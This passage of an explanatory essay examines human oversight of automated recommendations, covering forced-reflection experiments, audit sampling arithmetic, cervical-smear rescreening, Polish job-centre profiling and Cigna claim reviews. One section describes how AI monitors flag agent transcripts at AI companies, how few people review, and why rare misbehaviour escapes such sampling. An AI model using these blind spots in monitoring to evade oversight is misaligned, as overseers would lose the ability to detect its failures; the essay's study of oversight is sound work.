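Forced reflection more than tripled the share of people who got the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but they were still right far less often than people who had no AI. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that the strictest one is worth the extra trouble, though it may have been too small to detect a difference.

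Overall accuracy hardly changed. The table implies that forced reflection raised accuracy by roughly 19 points on meals where the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 points where the AI was right, from about 72% among people who saw the suggestion at once to about 67%. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. These figures are estimates from adjusted averages, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also says that the forcing designs reduced reliance on correct predictions.

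The benefit seemed to go mainly to people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who identified both the ingredient and its best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among people with a low need for cognition, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But the two groups gained almost equally (21 and 17 percentage points) on identifying the ingredient alone, so the evidence of unequal benefit depends on the harder measure of getting both right.

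Users rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). Their ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system again were slightly but not significantly lower. People who enjoyed thinking gained most from the forcing designs but trusted and liked them significantly less. Across all the designs, people handled the AI's mistakes worst when they trusted and liked the system most. A company that chooses a review screen by asking planners which one they prefer may therefore pick the one on which they catch the fewest errors.

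### Later experiments are less encouraging

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted flaw. Some people took a short quiz on the plan's assumptions. Others considered what would happen if a key step changed, did both exercises, or did neither. According to the abstract, the quiz reduced overreliance the most, but it was significantly better only than the what-if exercise. No exercise significantly changed how often people accepted flawed work, compared with doing neither. A further analysis, which adjusted for the task and the person, found that people who took the quiz gave less accurate feedback than the control group. This contradicts the raw averages, so even the direction of the effect is unclear. People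 rated the two exercises together as the most helpful, but doing both did not make them significantly more accurate.

The reviewers in that experiment saw the AI's work before they did any exercise, so they were already anchored to it. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Qin and colleagues that is more favourable to thinking first. In it, writers who came up with ideas on their own before getting AI help produced more original ideas than writers who had the AI from the start. However, producing original ideas is a different task from catching errors.

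A simple warning may work as well as one that requires a written response. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. People followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations with no warning and 53.7% when a separate program warned them as the steering happened. When the warning also required a written response, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either. Each group had only about 30 people, too few to rule out that the writing helped a little or got in the way.

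Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which Vejandla and colleagues had 373 people judge the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with biased AI advice. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

These results may be compatible with the meal experiment. Half of the people in that experiment could find the right ingredient just by looking at the picture, so making them look was useful. But thinking harder about whether a stranger will become violent doesn't supply the missing information. If this explanation is right, forced reflection should help most with orders like the tomatoes, where the planner can find the answer in the sales history, and least where the planner would be guessing too.

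### Explanations, reasons and facts

Replacing this friction with an explanation of why the software wants 1,200 cases may not help a planner spot a flaw, because explanations often make people more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2021 study by the University of Washington and Microsoft with that result. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist interviewed for the article, says explanations often create an illusion of understanding. People seem to treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without working through it.

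The exception is an explanation that makes checking easier than doing the task from scratch. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* found this in five studies with 731 people. A planner would take as long to verify "Demand is rising in this category" as to make a fresh forecast. Checking "1,200 cases at 12 tins per case, from the price list dated 3 March" takes seconds, and a planner with the current list to hand would see that the pack size is out of date.

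In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) makes the related criticism that forcing designs, even when they hold back the recommendation, usually explain only that recommendation, not the alternatives. Miller proposes showing evidence for and against each option. For the tomatoes, that might be a list of what the company ordered and sold in each recent week, with no quantity marked as the answer.

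Many approval screens let people accept with one click but make them write something to reject. This makes accepting easier, especially late in the day. Asking for a reason in both cases removes the difference, provided that people must support an acceptance with a fact, as they would a change. A planner trying to justify 1,200 cases of tomatoes would not find such a fact. There is little direct evidence that written reasons help. Ghosh and colleagues cite the meal experiment to show the value of asking people why the AI might be wrong, but none of the experiment's three designs asked that question. The written response in *AI Watchdog* had no detectable benefit.

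With a source checklist, the planner records facts instead of arguments. Before seeing the recommendation, the planner types in the pack size from the supplier's current price list, then looks up and enters last week's sales and the stock count. The software can then highlight any values that differ from its own. According to Buçinca and colleagues, medical studies indicate that measures used at the moment of decision, including checklists, improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias does. The checklist should be short, and because it can't catch faults it doesn't cover, its items should come from the record of past errors.

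### "Look at this" or "do this"

The screen could also omit the recommendation altogether. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles. In some games, players received an attention signal, which marked the current position as critical, or an action signal, which showed the best move. In others, they got no help. The article reports that players did better with either signal than without help. Action signals improved the immediate move, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. One said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." After attention signals, players slowed down, chose a better move and also played better afterwards.

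An attention signal alone gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of an action signal. Novices benefited less and often needed more explicit help. A new planner who sees only "this order is unusual" may not know what to do about it.

The advice in the chess games was excellent, so the experiment doesn't show how people cope with bad advice. An attention signal has an obvious advantage when advice is bad, because it gives people no answer to copy. But it has to stay neutral. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested advice on which treatments to avoid. When the AI wrongly warned against a good treatment plan, the share of people choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, although this kind of advice had little effect overall. A flag on the tomato order should therefore state what triggered it ("over three times average weekly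 sales") without suggesting whether the order is too high or too low ("probably too high").

The reaction plan's triggers already signal where attention is needed. The distributor could show planners the trigger and the evidence, ask them for a quantity, and then reveal the software's figure only when it is likely to help, such as when a planner is new to a product group. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people who got algorithmic advice only when it was likely to be useful made more accurate predictions than people who always got it, and were more responsive to the advice they did get.

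### When two people sign

Many hospitals have two nurses check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it, and many companies require two signatures on a large payment. If one planner catches 60% of the wrong orders in the second-look queue and a second planner independently catches 60% of the rest, together they catch 84%. With 120 wrong orders in the queue each week, they would stop about 101, compared with 72 for one planner alone.

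The calculation assumes that the two checks are independent. If a nurse says "ten units of insulin, is that right?", the second nurse hears the answer before looking at the prescription. Each person may also take less care, the first assuming that someone will catch any slip and the second assuming that the first was careful. Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for the general tendency to make less effort in a group. If it cuts each planner's detection rate from 60% to 35%, the two together catch about 58% of errors, or 69 a week. That is fewer than one attentive planner would catch alone, and it takes twice the staff time. Two planners catch more than one attentive planner only if each detects more than about 37% of errors.

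Those figures are illustrative. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias also occurs in teams. This is a good reason not to assume the 84%, but it doesn't show how much each person's attention suffers.

Blind double reading restores some of the independence. Two planners each decide how many tomatoes to order without seeing the recommendation or the other's answer. If their answers are within, say, 10% of each other, the company orders the average. Otherwise, a third planner decides after seeing the evidence and both answers, but not who gave them. The company can also see from the record if one of the first two planners keeps being overruled.

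Planners who can't see each other's answers may still rely on the same evidence. If both take the pack size from the same out-of-date screen, they will agree on the wrong order, and their agreement will make it look safe. One of them should therefore work from the supplier's documents.

### Why forced reflection suits a minority of orders

Suppose forced reflection affected the distributor's planners as it did the people in the meal experiment, so that they corrected 19 percentage points more of the wrong orders and spoiled 5 points more of the good ones. If an uncaught error costs €500 and a spoiled order €200, as before, and an extra minute of a planner's time costs €1, the weekly results would be as follows.

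| | All 10,000 orders | The 1,050 orders the plan sends to people |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors caught | 38 | 23 |
| Saving | €19,000 | €11,400 |
| Extra good orders spoiled | 490 | 47 |
| Cost of spoiled orders | €98,000 | €9,300 |
| Cost of extra time | €10,000 | €1,050 |
| Net result | −€89,000 | +€1,050 |

On these figures, forced reflection is worthwhile only where more than about one order in ten is wrong. Planners would probably wrongly change fewer good orders than the online workers did, since they know their products, but the direction of the result wouldn't change. False overrides cause most of the harm, and the company can limit them. For example, it might let a planner's first answer change the order only if that answer differs from the recommendation by more than a fifth and the planner can name a fact that explains the gap.

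Irritation is harder to estimate. In Communications of the ACM, Riva says that professionals may accept friction in high-stakes work, but that people doing routine tasks typically abandon systems that demand thought. Planners can't abandon the company's ordering system, but they can type "100" into every first-answer box to get to the recommendation. Repetition makes this more likely. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people gradually tune out repeated warnings, although changing a warning's appearance slows this.

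Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing designs only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially. A company can select those cases in its reaction plan by linking each trigger to a procedure. An order flagged for missing or mismatched data could get a source checklist. An unusually large order for an established product could get a decide-first screen, because the planner can use the sales history to find the answer. Blind double reading takes at least two planners' time, so the company might keep it for the few dozen largest non-returnable orders.

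For urgent orders, the screen should instead show the recommendation at once. Poulidis and colleagues recommend action signals when speed matters more than reflection, as long as the advice is reliable. In the emergency study, a few people hadn't answered when the countdown ended. If a milk order reaches a planner ten minutes before the supplier's cut-off and the recommendation is delayed, the planner may run out of time, and the default quantity will go through without anyone judging it.

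## How many decisions to sample, and which ones

A decide-first screen or a second signature is worth using only if planners then catch more errors, and the company can't tell from the approval log whether they do. It needs a review sample to find out. A reviewer goes back to the evidence for each sampled order and works out whether the final quantity was right. This takes about four minutes an order, so the company has to choose how many orders to examine and where to draw them from.

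### Missed errors are among the approvals

Reviewing the orders that planners changed shows how many good recommendations they spoiled. It can't show the errors they missed, because a planner who misses an error leaves the order as it was. Managers naturally want to review changed orders and others where something happened, such as those that a trigger flagged.

Under the distributor's plan, 120 of the week's 200 wrong orders go to planners. If the planners catch 60% of these, they accept the other 48. The remaining 80 go out unexamined on the follow-directly route. Suppose several suppliers then shrink their cases from 24 tins to 20. The change is too small to set off any trigger, and errors on that route rise from 80 a week to 300. Neither the second-look queue nor a review of flagged orders would show the increase.

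A sample drawn from the recommendations also leaves out orders the software never proposed. To find errors of omission, the reviewer should pick some products from the catalogue and ask whether each should have been ordered that week.

### Random, stratified and risk-based samples

In a simple random sample, every order has the same chance of being selected. Stratified sampling divides the orders into groups, such as one for each planner or each route, and draws at random within each group. Risk-based sampling concentrates on the orders that seem most likely to be wrong, or that would do the most harm if they were.

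Suppose the company can review 300 orders a week, which takes 20 hours. A simple random sample would contain only about 32 of the 1,050 orders that planners examined, with one or two uncaught errors among them. If the company instead samples 150 orders from the planners' queue and 150 from the follow-directly route, it can expect about seven uncaught errors from the queue and one from the route.

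The company then has to weight the results. Eight errors in 300 orders looks like an error rate of 2.7%, but the sample deliberately includes a larger share of orders from the queue, where errors are more common. Seven errors in the 150 sampled queue orders scales up to 49 among all 1,050, and one error in the 150 other sampled orders scales up to about 60 among all 8,950. The total is 109, or 1.1% of all orders, close to the true figure of 1.3%.

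The even split makes the estimate of the overall total slightly less precise. Its standard error, the typical size of an estimate's chance error, is 71 errors a week, compared with 65 for a simple random sample. But the standard error for the planners' own misses falls from 39 to 18.

If a manager picks 300 orders that look suspicious, the results can't be weighted, because nobody knows what chance the other orders had of being picked. The number of errors found could also fall either because the planners have improved or because the manager has become worse at guessing. A company that wants to concentrate on risky orders can avoid these problems by giving them a higher chance of selection, while keeping every order's chance known and above zero.

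### How many cases it takes

If a share *q* of decisions contain an uncaught error, the chance that a random sample of *n* decisions includes at least one is:

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Suppose 2% of the ordinary orders a planner reviews are wrong. If the planner catches none of these errors, *q* is 2%, and a sample of 149 cases has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the planner catches 60% of them, *q* is 0.8%, and the same chance requires 373 cases. The reaction plan changes these numbers by concentrating errors in the planners' queue.

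| Where the sample comes from | Uncaught error rate | Cases for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Planners' queue, nothing caught | 11.4% | 25 |
| Planners' queue, 60% caught | 4.6% | 65 |
| Unsorted orders, nothing caught | 2.0% | 149 |
| Follow-directly route | 0.9% | 334 |
| Unsorted orders, 60% caught | 0.8% | 373 |

The formula also works in reverse. If a sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the uncaught error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. A clean sample of 30 orders only rules out error rates above about 10%, which is almost no reassurance when the software itself is wrong 2% of the time.

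Finding one error isn't much evidence against a planner either. In 149 unsorted orders, the planner who catches 60% still has a 70% chance of having let at least one through. To distinguish this planner from one who catches nothing, the company has to count errors. Let *q*₀ be the acceptable rate (0.8%) and *q*₁ the rate it wants to detect (2%). For a test that wrongly accuses a good planner 5% of the time and detects the inattentive one 80% of the time, the usual approximation is:

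$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}+0.842\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)}}{q_1-q_0}\right)^2$$

This gives about 490 cases for each planner. In that sample, the good planner would leave about four errors and the inattentive one about ten. The calculation assumes that the company set 0.8% as its standard in advance. If it has no standard and can only compare the two planners, the company needs about 1,180 cases from each, because chance affects both counts.

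At four minutes a case, checking 490 cases takes 33 hours for one planner and 163 hours for all five. That is about four weeks of full-time work for one reviewer, and few companies would spend that long checking five people. In the planners' queue, the same test needs only about 80 cases per planner, which take a little over five hours. A good reaction plan therefore makes the planners much quicker to check, as well as giving them more to find. Planting errors in the queue would be quicker still, because every planted case tests the planner.

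### Why a fixed percentage is a poor rule

Many organisations skip this arithmetic and review a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%. How much a sample reveals depends almost entirely on the number of cases in it, and hardly at all on what share of the total they are. Ten per cent of a full-time planner's 2,000 orders is 200, which gives a 98% chance of including an error if 2% are wrong. For a part-time planner with 300 orders, it is 30 cases and a 45% chance. To reach 95% for the part-timer, the company would have to review about 120 of the 300. (This is fewer than 149 because the sample is now a large part of the whole.)

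The share of decisions that people review can also fall as volume grows. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* gives the example of an insurer that goes from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 when it introduces AI. The review team doesn't grow, so the share it reviews falls from 10% to 5%, but the insurer can still point to a documented process of human review. The article argues that this weakens oversight, and that an audit percentage is meaningful only in relation to the decision it applies to.

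This is only half right about the drift. The insurer now reviews 250 decisions a week instead of 100, so it can estimate its error rate more precisely. But if reviewers are also meant to correct mistakes, the drift matters a great deal, because a team that reads a random 5% of decisions can correct at most about 5% of the errors. Organisations that set a percentage often haven't decided whether the sample is meant only to measure errors or also to correct them.

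### The 10% rule for cervical smears

American laboratories that read cervical smears have long had to recheck a fixed percentage of their results. For a Pap smear, a clinician takes cells from the cervix, and a technician called a cytotechnologist examines the slide under a microscope for abnormal cells. Nearly all slides are normal. After press reports of poor work in the 1980s, Congress passed a law in 1988 that led to national standards.

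The rules require laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of the slides that cytotechnologists read as negative. The laboratory must choose these slides at random from the whole caseload, but also include slides from women at higher risk where it can identify them. Readers shouldn't know in advance which of their slides a colleague will check. The laboratory must finish rescreening before it reports the results, so that it can still correct mistakes. New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2021) applies the 10% to each cytotechnologist separately, which stratifies the sample by person.

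The US CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* explains how to use rescreening to calculate a laboratory's false-negative rate, the share of abnormal slides it missed. If a laboratory finds 20 abnormal slides among 1,000, and a rescreen of the other 980 finds five more, the rate is 5/25, or 20%. The best that human readers can achieve is about 5%, and a rate above 20% may indicate a problem. According to the guidance, a focused review of high-risk cases helps to identify problem areas, but only random rescreening can produce a false-negative rate or a fair comparison between laboratories.

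In that example the laboratory rescreened every negative slide. If it had rescreened only 10%, there would have been a 59% chance that the sample contained none of the five missed slides, in which case the laboratory would have reported a false-negative rate of zero. The lowest estimate above zero would have been 33%, because one missed slide in the sample would have implied ten in total. A 10% sample becomes informative only when a laboratory accumulates many thousands of slides.

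According to CDC guidance, a complete rescreen is rarely productive. The guidance gives the example of a Rhode Island hospital that temporarily closed its laboratory in 1993, after inspectors found serious deficiencies, and started a review of almost 30,000 slides. The laboratory had been right on 99.4% of them. But a laboratory can be that accurate and still miss many of the abnormal slides, because most slides are normal, just as a planner who approves everything is right 98% of the time. If the laboratory had found 20 abnormal slides per 1,000, as in the example above, and all its errors were missed abnormalities, it would have missed another six per 1,000, a false-negative rate of 23%.

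### How well the rescreen finds errors and poor readers

Random samples of negative slides contain few errors. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* lists one study in which a random sample of 2,124 slides had an error rate of 0.2%, or about four slides. Targeted samples can contain many more. In another study, at a state laboratory, reviewers found missed abnormalities in 0.7% of a random sample, 1.5% of slides from high-risk women and 13.6% of earlier slides from women who later had a serious abnormality. Those earlier slides are a good place to look for mistakes, but they are very little help in estimating the laboratory's overall error rate because they were chosen with hindsight.

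*Eficiência do pré-escrutínio rápido, revisão aleatória de 10% e critérios clínicos* (Tavares, 2007) compared three methods of checking the same 6,135 smears in Goiânia, Brazil.

| Method | Extra abnormal smears found |
|---|---|
| Random review of 10% | 7 |
| Review of negative smears from women with clinical risk factors | 32 |
| Rapid prescreening of every smear | 132 |

In rapid prescreening, another reader looks quickly at each slide before the full reading. It did best partly because it covered every slide, while the random review covered a tenth. But even multiplied by ten, the seven errors the random review found come to 70, about half of what prescreening found. The random review also recognised only 54% of the abnormal slides in its own sample. It found none of the high-grade lesions, which are the most likely to become cancer.

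Prescreening takes longer in total than fully rereading a tenth of the slides. Readers at a Canadian laboratory prescreened a slide in 45 to 90 seconds, which would come to between 77 and 153 hours for the Brazilian smears. A full reading takes at least 4.8 minutes under US rules, according to *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* (Faison, 2012), so fully rereading a tenth of the smears would take at least 49 hours. By this rough estimate, prescreening used at most about three times as much labour and found 19 times as many errors.

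*Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) is the source of the Canadian timings and also explains why rescreening makes laboratories look more accurate than they are. Most laboratories that use it report catching well over 95% of abnormal slides, but large blinded studies put the figure at around 80%. The estimates are too high because the second reader misses most of what the first one missed. *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) measured this in a large trial. Rescreening caught only 30% of missed slides when even the mildest abnormality counted, and none when only more serious ones did.

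Rescreening can miss many of the abnormal slides that the first reader missed, because those slides tend to be difficult and the prevalence effect makes rare errors even harder to spot. If a laboratory catches 80 of 100 abnormal slides and the rescreen recognises six of the other 20, the laboratory will calculate that it catches 80 out of 86, or 93%, when it actually catches 80%.

A distributor's reviewer can make the same mistake, particularly when rereading orders that a colleague has already approved. If the reviewer recognises a share *r* of the errors in the sample, *q* in the formula becomes *rq*. With *r* at 30%, detecting a planner who catches no errors takes 498 cases instead of 149.

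Rapid prescreening can correct for this. The prescreener and the full reader judge each slide separately, so the abnormal slides that the full reader finds show how often the prescreener overlooks one. If the prescreener caught 75% of the abnormal slides that the full reader found, and also found 15 that the full reader missed, the full reader probably missed about 20 in total. The distributor could do the same by having a second person judge a sample of orders before seeing what the planner did.

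With this method, Renshaw and colleagues estimated from 51,792 slides that individual readers caught between 64% and 100% of the abnormal ones. Some of that range is luck, because the reader with the fewest slides had only 281, of which about nine would have been abnormal at the laboratory's usual rate. But if readers really do differ this much, the 10% rule is unlikely to show it.

Suppose two readers each see 5,000 slides a year, 150 of them abnormal. An average reader catches 88% of the abnormal ones, the laboratory's average in the later part of the study, and misses 18. A poor reader catches 64% and misses 54. A random tenth of their negative slides will include about two of the average reader's misses and five of the poor reader's. If rescreening detects 30% of these, there is a one-in-five chance that a year of checking will reveal no misses by the poor reader and a two-in-five chance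 that it will reveal at least one by the average reader, so a supervisor who acted on the results would often speak to the wrong person.

How often each reader calls a slide abnormal is a sign of trouble that takes less work to measure. When the laboratory as a whole caught 85% of abnormal slides, this rate had a correlation of 0.83 with the share of abnormal slides each reader caught. The correlation fell to 0.28 when the laboratory caught 88%, and disappeared among a subset of readers who together caught 95%. The closest equivalent for planners is the override rate, the share of all recommendations that they change or reject. A very low override rate is a reason to sample more of that planner's orders, especially when the team is doing badly. But these correlations come from only 11 to 15 readers, and the override rate alone is not enough to judge a planner.

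### AutoPap and the slides nobody reads

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the AutoPap machine as a first reader of Pap smears. According to Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*, a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories found it more accurate overall than existing practice, with fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. AutoPap ranks slides by how likely they are to contain abnormal cells. It can identify up to 25% as normal, and cytotechnologists read the rest.

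AutoPap could also choose slides for quality control, which would replace a random check with a risk-based one. This should find more errors per slide checked, because AutoPap selects the most suspicious negatives. But it uses the same score to exempt slides from human reading, so an abnormal slide with a low score would be neither read by a person nor chosen for checking. Only a random sample that includes the exempt slides could find the mistake.

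Random rescreening continued with later machines. FocalPoint GS, which directs a reader to particular parts of a slide, also selects slides for quality control. Faison reports that in the studies behind the approval of this kind of machine, laboratories rescreened at least 10%, whether or not the first reading used the machine.

### Fifty transcripts from a hundred thousand flags

Some AI companies now review a far smaller share than any laboratory would. At Anthropic, AI agents write code and do research, and other AI systems monitor the transcripts. These monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, brings together these figures from Anthropic's own publications.

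The flags amount to one or two in every thousand transcripts, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform. People therefore read at most about one in a million of them. The same report estimates that OpenAI sends between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 coding-agent transcripts to people for review.

Anthropic's 50 cases are those left after a second automated stage removes likely false alarms, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an online commentary on the company's own document. If the filter is good, this is a sensible use of a few hours of expert time, because most of the 100,000 flags are probably harmless. But the sample isn't random. The reviewers see only cases that both automated stages selected as suspicious, so they can't tell how much either stage misses.

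Adding a random sample of unflagged transcripts is worthwhile because it can reveal common failures that the monitors overlook, but it is close to useless for finding very rare and serious ones. If people read 50 random unflagged transcripts a week for a year and found nothing wrong, they could rule out only problem rates above about 0.12%. At 50 million transcripts a week, that would still allow for about 58,000 bad ones each week. To have a 95% chance of finding a kind of misbehaviour that occurs once in a million transcripts, they would have to read three million. For such rare failures, Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the monitors and the reviewers with planted flaws instead.

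### Dividing the distributor's sample

The distributor is in a much easier position because its errors are common enough to count. It still has to choose between finding errors and measuring them. Reviewing a random draw of 150 orders from the follow-directly route takes ten hours and finds one or two errors. A manager could easily find more by going to the suppliers who recently changed their packaging. But the manager can look only for problems somebody has already thought of, and the random draw is the company's best chance of learning about the rest.

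With 300 reviews a week, the company could reasonably check 100 orders from the planners' queue (20 for each planner), 150 from the follow-directly route, and 50 from wherever the supply manager is most worried. The first two groups should be chosen at random, and the company should leave the manager's 50 out of its error rates. Four weeks would provide 80 orders for each planner, enough to tell one who catches 60% of errors from one who catches none. They would also provide 600 orders from the follow-directly route, containing about five errors. If smaller cases of tins pushed the errors on that route from 80 a week to 300, the reviewer would find about 20 in four weeks.

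The company can start with these proportions and change them as results come in. It should draw the sample after the planners have made their decisions, so that they can't take extra care over the orders they know somebody will check.

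## What a sampled decision can and cannot show about reasoning

Reviewers can learn very little about the planner from most of the orders in a sample, because the software is usually right. If it suggests 40 cases of soup, a planner who accepts after studying the sales history places the same order as one who accepts without looking.

Suppose one planner catches 60% of wrong recommendations and wrongly changes 1% of correct ones, while another approves everything unread. The first approves 99% of correct recommendations and the second approves all of them, so seeing a correct one approved barely helps tell the planners apart. A missed error is more informative because the second planner is two and a half times as likely to miss it, and only the first planner could have caught one. Outcomes therefore help distinguish the two planners almost only when the software was wrong, which is one order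 in fifty overall and about one in nine in the second-look queue.

### Two planners with the same override rate

The override rate is easy to calculate from an approval log. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide for organisations, suggests tracking it, but only as a starting point for further investigation. The example below shows why. Two planners working without a reaction plan each review 10,000 recommendations over five weeks, of which 200 are wrong. One is the attentive planner described above, and the other changes orders at random.

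| | Attentive planner | Random planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations changed | 120 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Correct recommendations changed | 98 of 9,800 | 214 of 9,800 |
| Override rate | 2.18% | 2.18% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 2% |
| False override rate | 1% | 2% |

If *e* is the software's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate, the override rate *o* is:

$$o = e\,d + (1-e)\,f$$

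This is one equation with two unknowns. When *e* is 2%, a planner with an override rate of 2.18% could be catching every error, none, or any share in between. The rate also changes when the software does. If the software's error rate fell to 1%, the attentive planner's override rate would fall to 1.59%, and a manager could easily mistake that drop for complacency.

A very low override rate is more useful, because a planner can't catch more errors than the number of orders they change. If *o* is the override rate and *e* is the error rate, the detection rate is at most *o*/*e*. A planner who changes 0.5% of orders when 2% are wrong has caught at most a quarter of the errors.

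A reviewer has to examine both changed and accepted orders to measure the two rates separately. About 55% of the orders the attentive planner changes had been wrong before the change, compared with 2% for the random planner, so checking 20 changed orders from each will almost always distinguish them. Errors among accepted orders are much rarer, so the reviewer needs the larger samples discussed in the previous section to measure them.

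If the company already has a good estimate of the software's error rate, *e*, it can calculate the detection rate more quickly by multiplying the share of changes that catch a real error by *o* and dividing by *e*. For the attentive planner, this is 0.55 × 2.18 / 2, or 60%. But if the software's true error rate were 4%, the same changes would imply a detection rate of only 30%.

### Hidden judgement in Polish job centres

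Poland introduced software in 2014 that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. The software scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 from an interview with the person. The counsellor could then change the profile. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one.

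This low rate doesn't show that the profiles were right. If one profile in twenty was wrong, counsellors could have corrected at most 12% of the errors by changing profiles. The true error rate is unknown because nobody had a record of the correct profiles.

Changing a profile was also more trouble than accepting it. The counsellor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. The Dutch Data Protection Authority quotes later research in which a counsellor recalled a trainer telling staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, counsellors worried that their managers might penalise them if someone later questioned a decision, but they made so few changes mainly because they had too little time to think each case through.

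The interview times support this. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. The following year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska infer that counsellors didn't ask some of the questions directly.

However, the override rate couldn't capture the judgement counsellors used when choosing which answers to enter. One question was about what made it hard for the person to take up work, and homelessness wasn't among the 22 possible answers. For homeless people, one counsellor chose "too much competition" if the problem was only the lack of an address, and "lack of job-search skills and self-presentation" if it was hygiene. These choices fed into the score but didn't count as overrides. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes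 staff who were critical of the software and worked around it without openly correcting it.

The same national figure covered very different practices. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer effectively made the decision in many areas, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment. After the Constitutional Court ruled against the system, the government decided to abolish it by December 2019.

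The distributor could have the same blind spot. A planner can adjust the stock count until the software proposes the quantity they want, which leaves no override on record. The company should therefore log changes to the software's inputs as well as to its recommendations.

### Seconds per claim at Cigna

Time per decision is most useful as evidence when it is very short. In March 2023, the American news organisation ProPublica reported on a claims system at the health insurer Cigna. The software checks whether the procedure on a claim matches the patient's diagnosis. If they don't match, it marks the claim for refusal and a company doctor signs off. Internal documents showed that doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said of approving the refusals, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

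An average review time limits how many cases can have received a much longer review. If the 1.2-second figure is right, the doctors can have spent a full minute on at most 2% of these claims, even if they spent no time on the others.

Cigna replied that the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It described the software as simple code matching, not AI, and said that doctors review the claims where the codes don't match. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors review the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

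The court has dismissed one of the patients' three legal claims and let some of the patients proceed with the other two. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026. The court has not yet decided how carefully the doctors reviewed the claims.

Part of this dispute is about what a review should involve. If a refusal depends only on whether two codes match, a doctor has little to examine, and a very quick decision could still be correct under the policy. If it depends on the patient's history, a second or two is far too short. A reaction plan can settle this in advance by listing the evidence the reviewer has to consult.

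Long times are much weaker evidence of care, because a planner may leave an order open while taking a phone call. Averages can also hide a sensible division of effort. A planner who spends 10 seconds on each of 180 orders and eight and a half minutes on each of another 20 averages one minute per order. Times for individual orders are more useful because they show whether the planner slows down for the unusual ones.

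Managers can distort the times too. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports the account of a doctor who was catching errors in patients' files, such as the wrong name or body part. She said her bosses told her to work faster. When staff are under that kind of pressure, short times may reflect the target they were set more than how they work.

### Which records the planner opened

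When a record is missing from the log of opened records, that is good evidence that the planner didn't check the information in that record. For example, if only the supplier's price list shows the new pack size for tinned tomatoes, a planner who never opened the list probably didn't check the pack size. However, the planner might have a paper copy or have just spoken to the supplier.

Opening a record doesn't show that the planner read it. A planner who knows that the company counts clicks can open the same three screens for every order and close them without reading them. It is more convincing when the planner opens different screens for different orders. Someone who opens the promotions calendar when sales jump, and the price list when the number of cases looks odd, is probably responding to the order.

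Time spent on a decision and the number of records opened also don't always increase together. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the less accurate tool took longer over each application but didn't open significantly more sections of the CV. A reviewer with only the click log would have missed the extra time.

### Reasons written afterwards, or by an AI assistant

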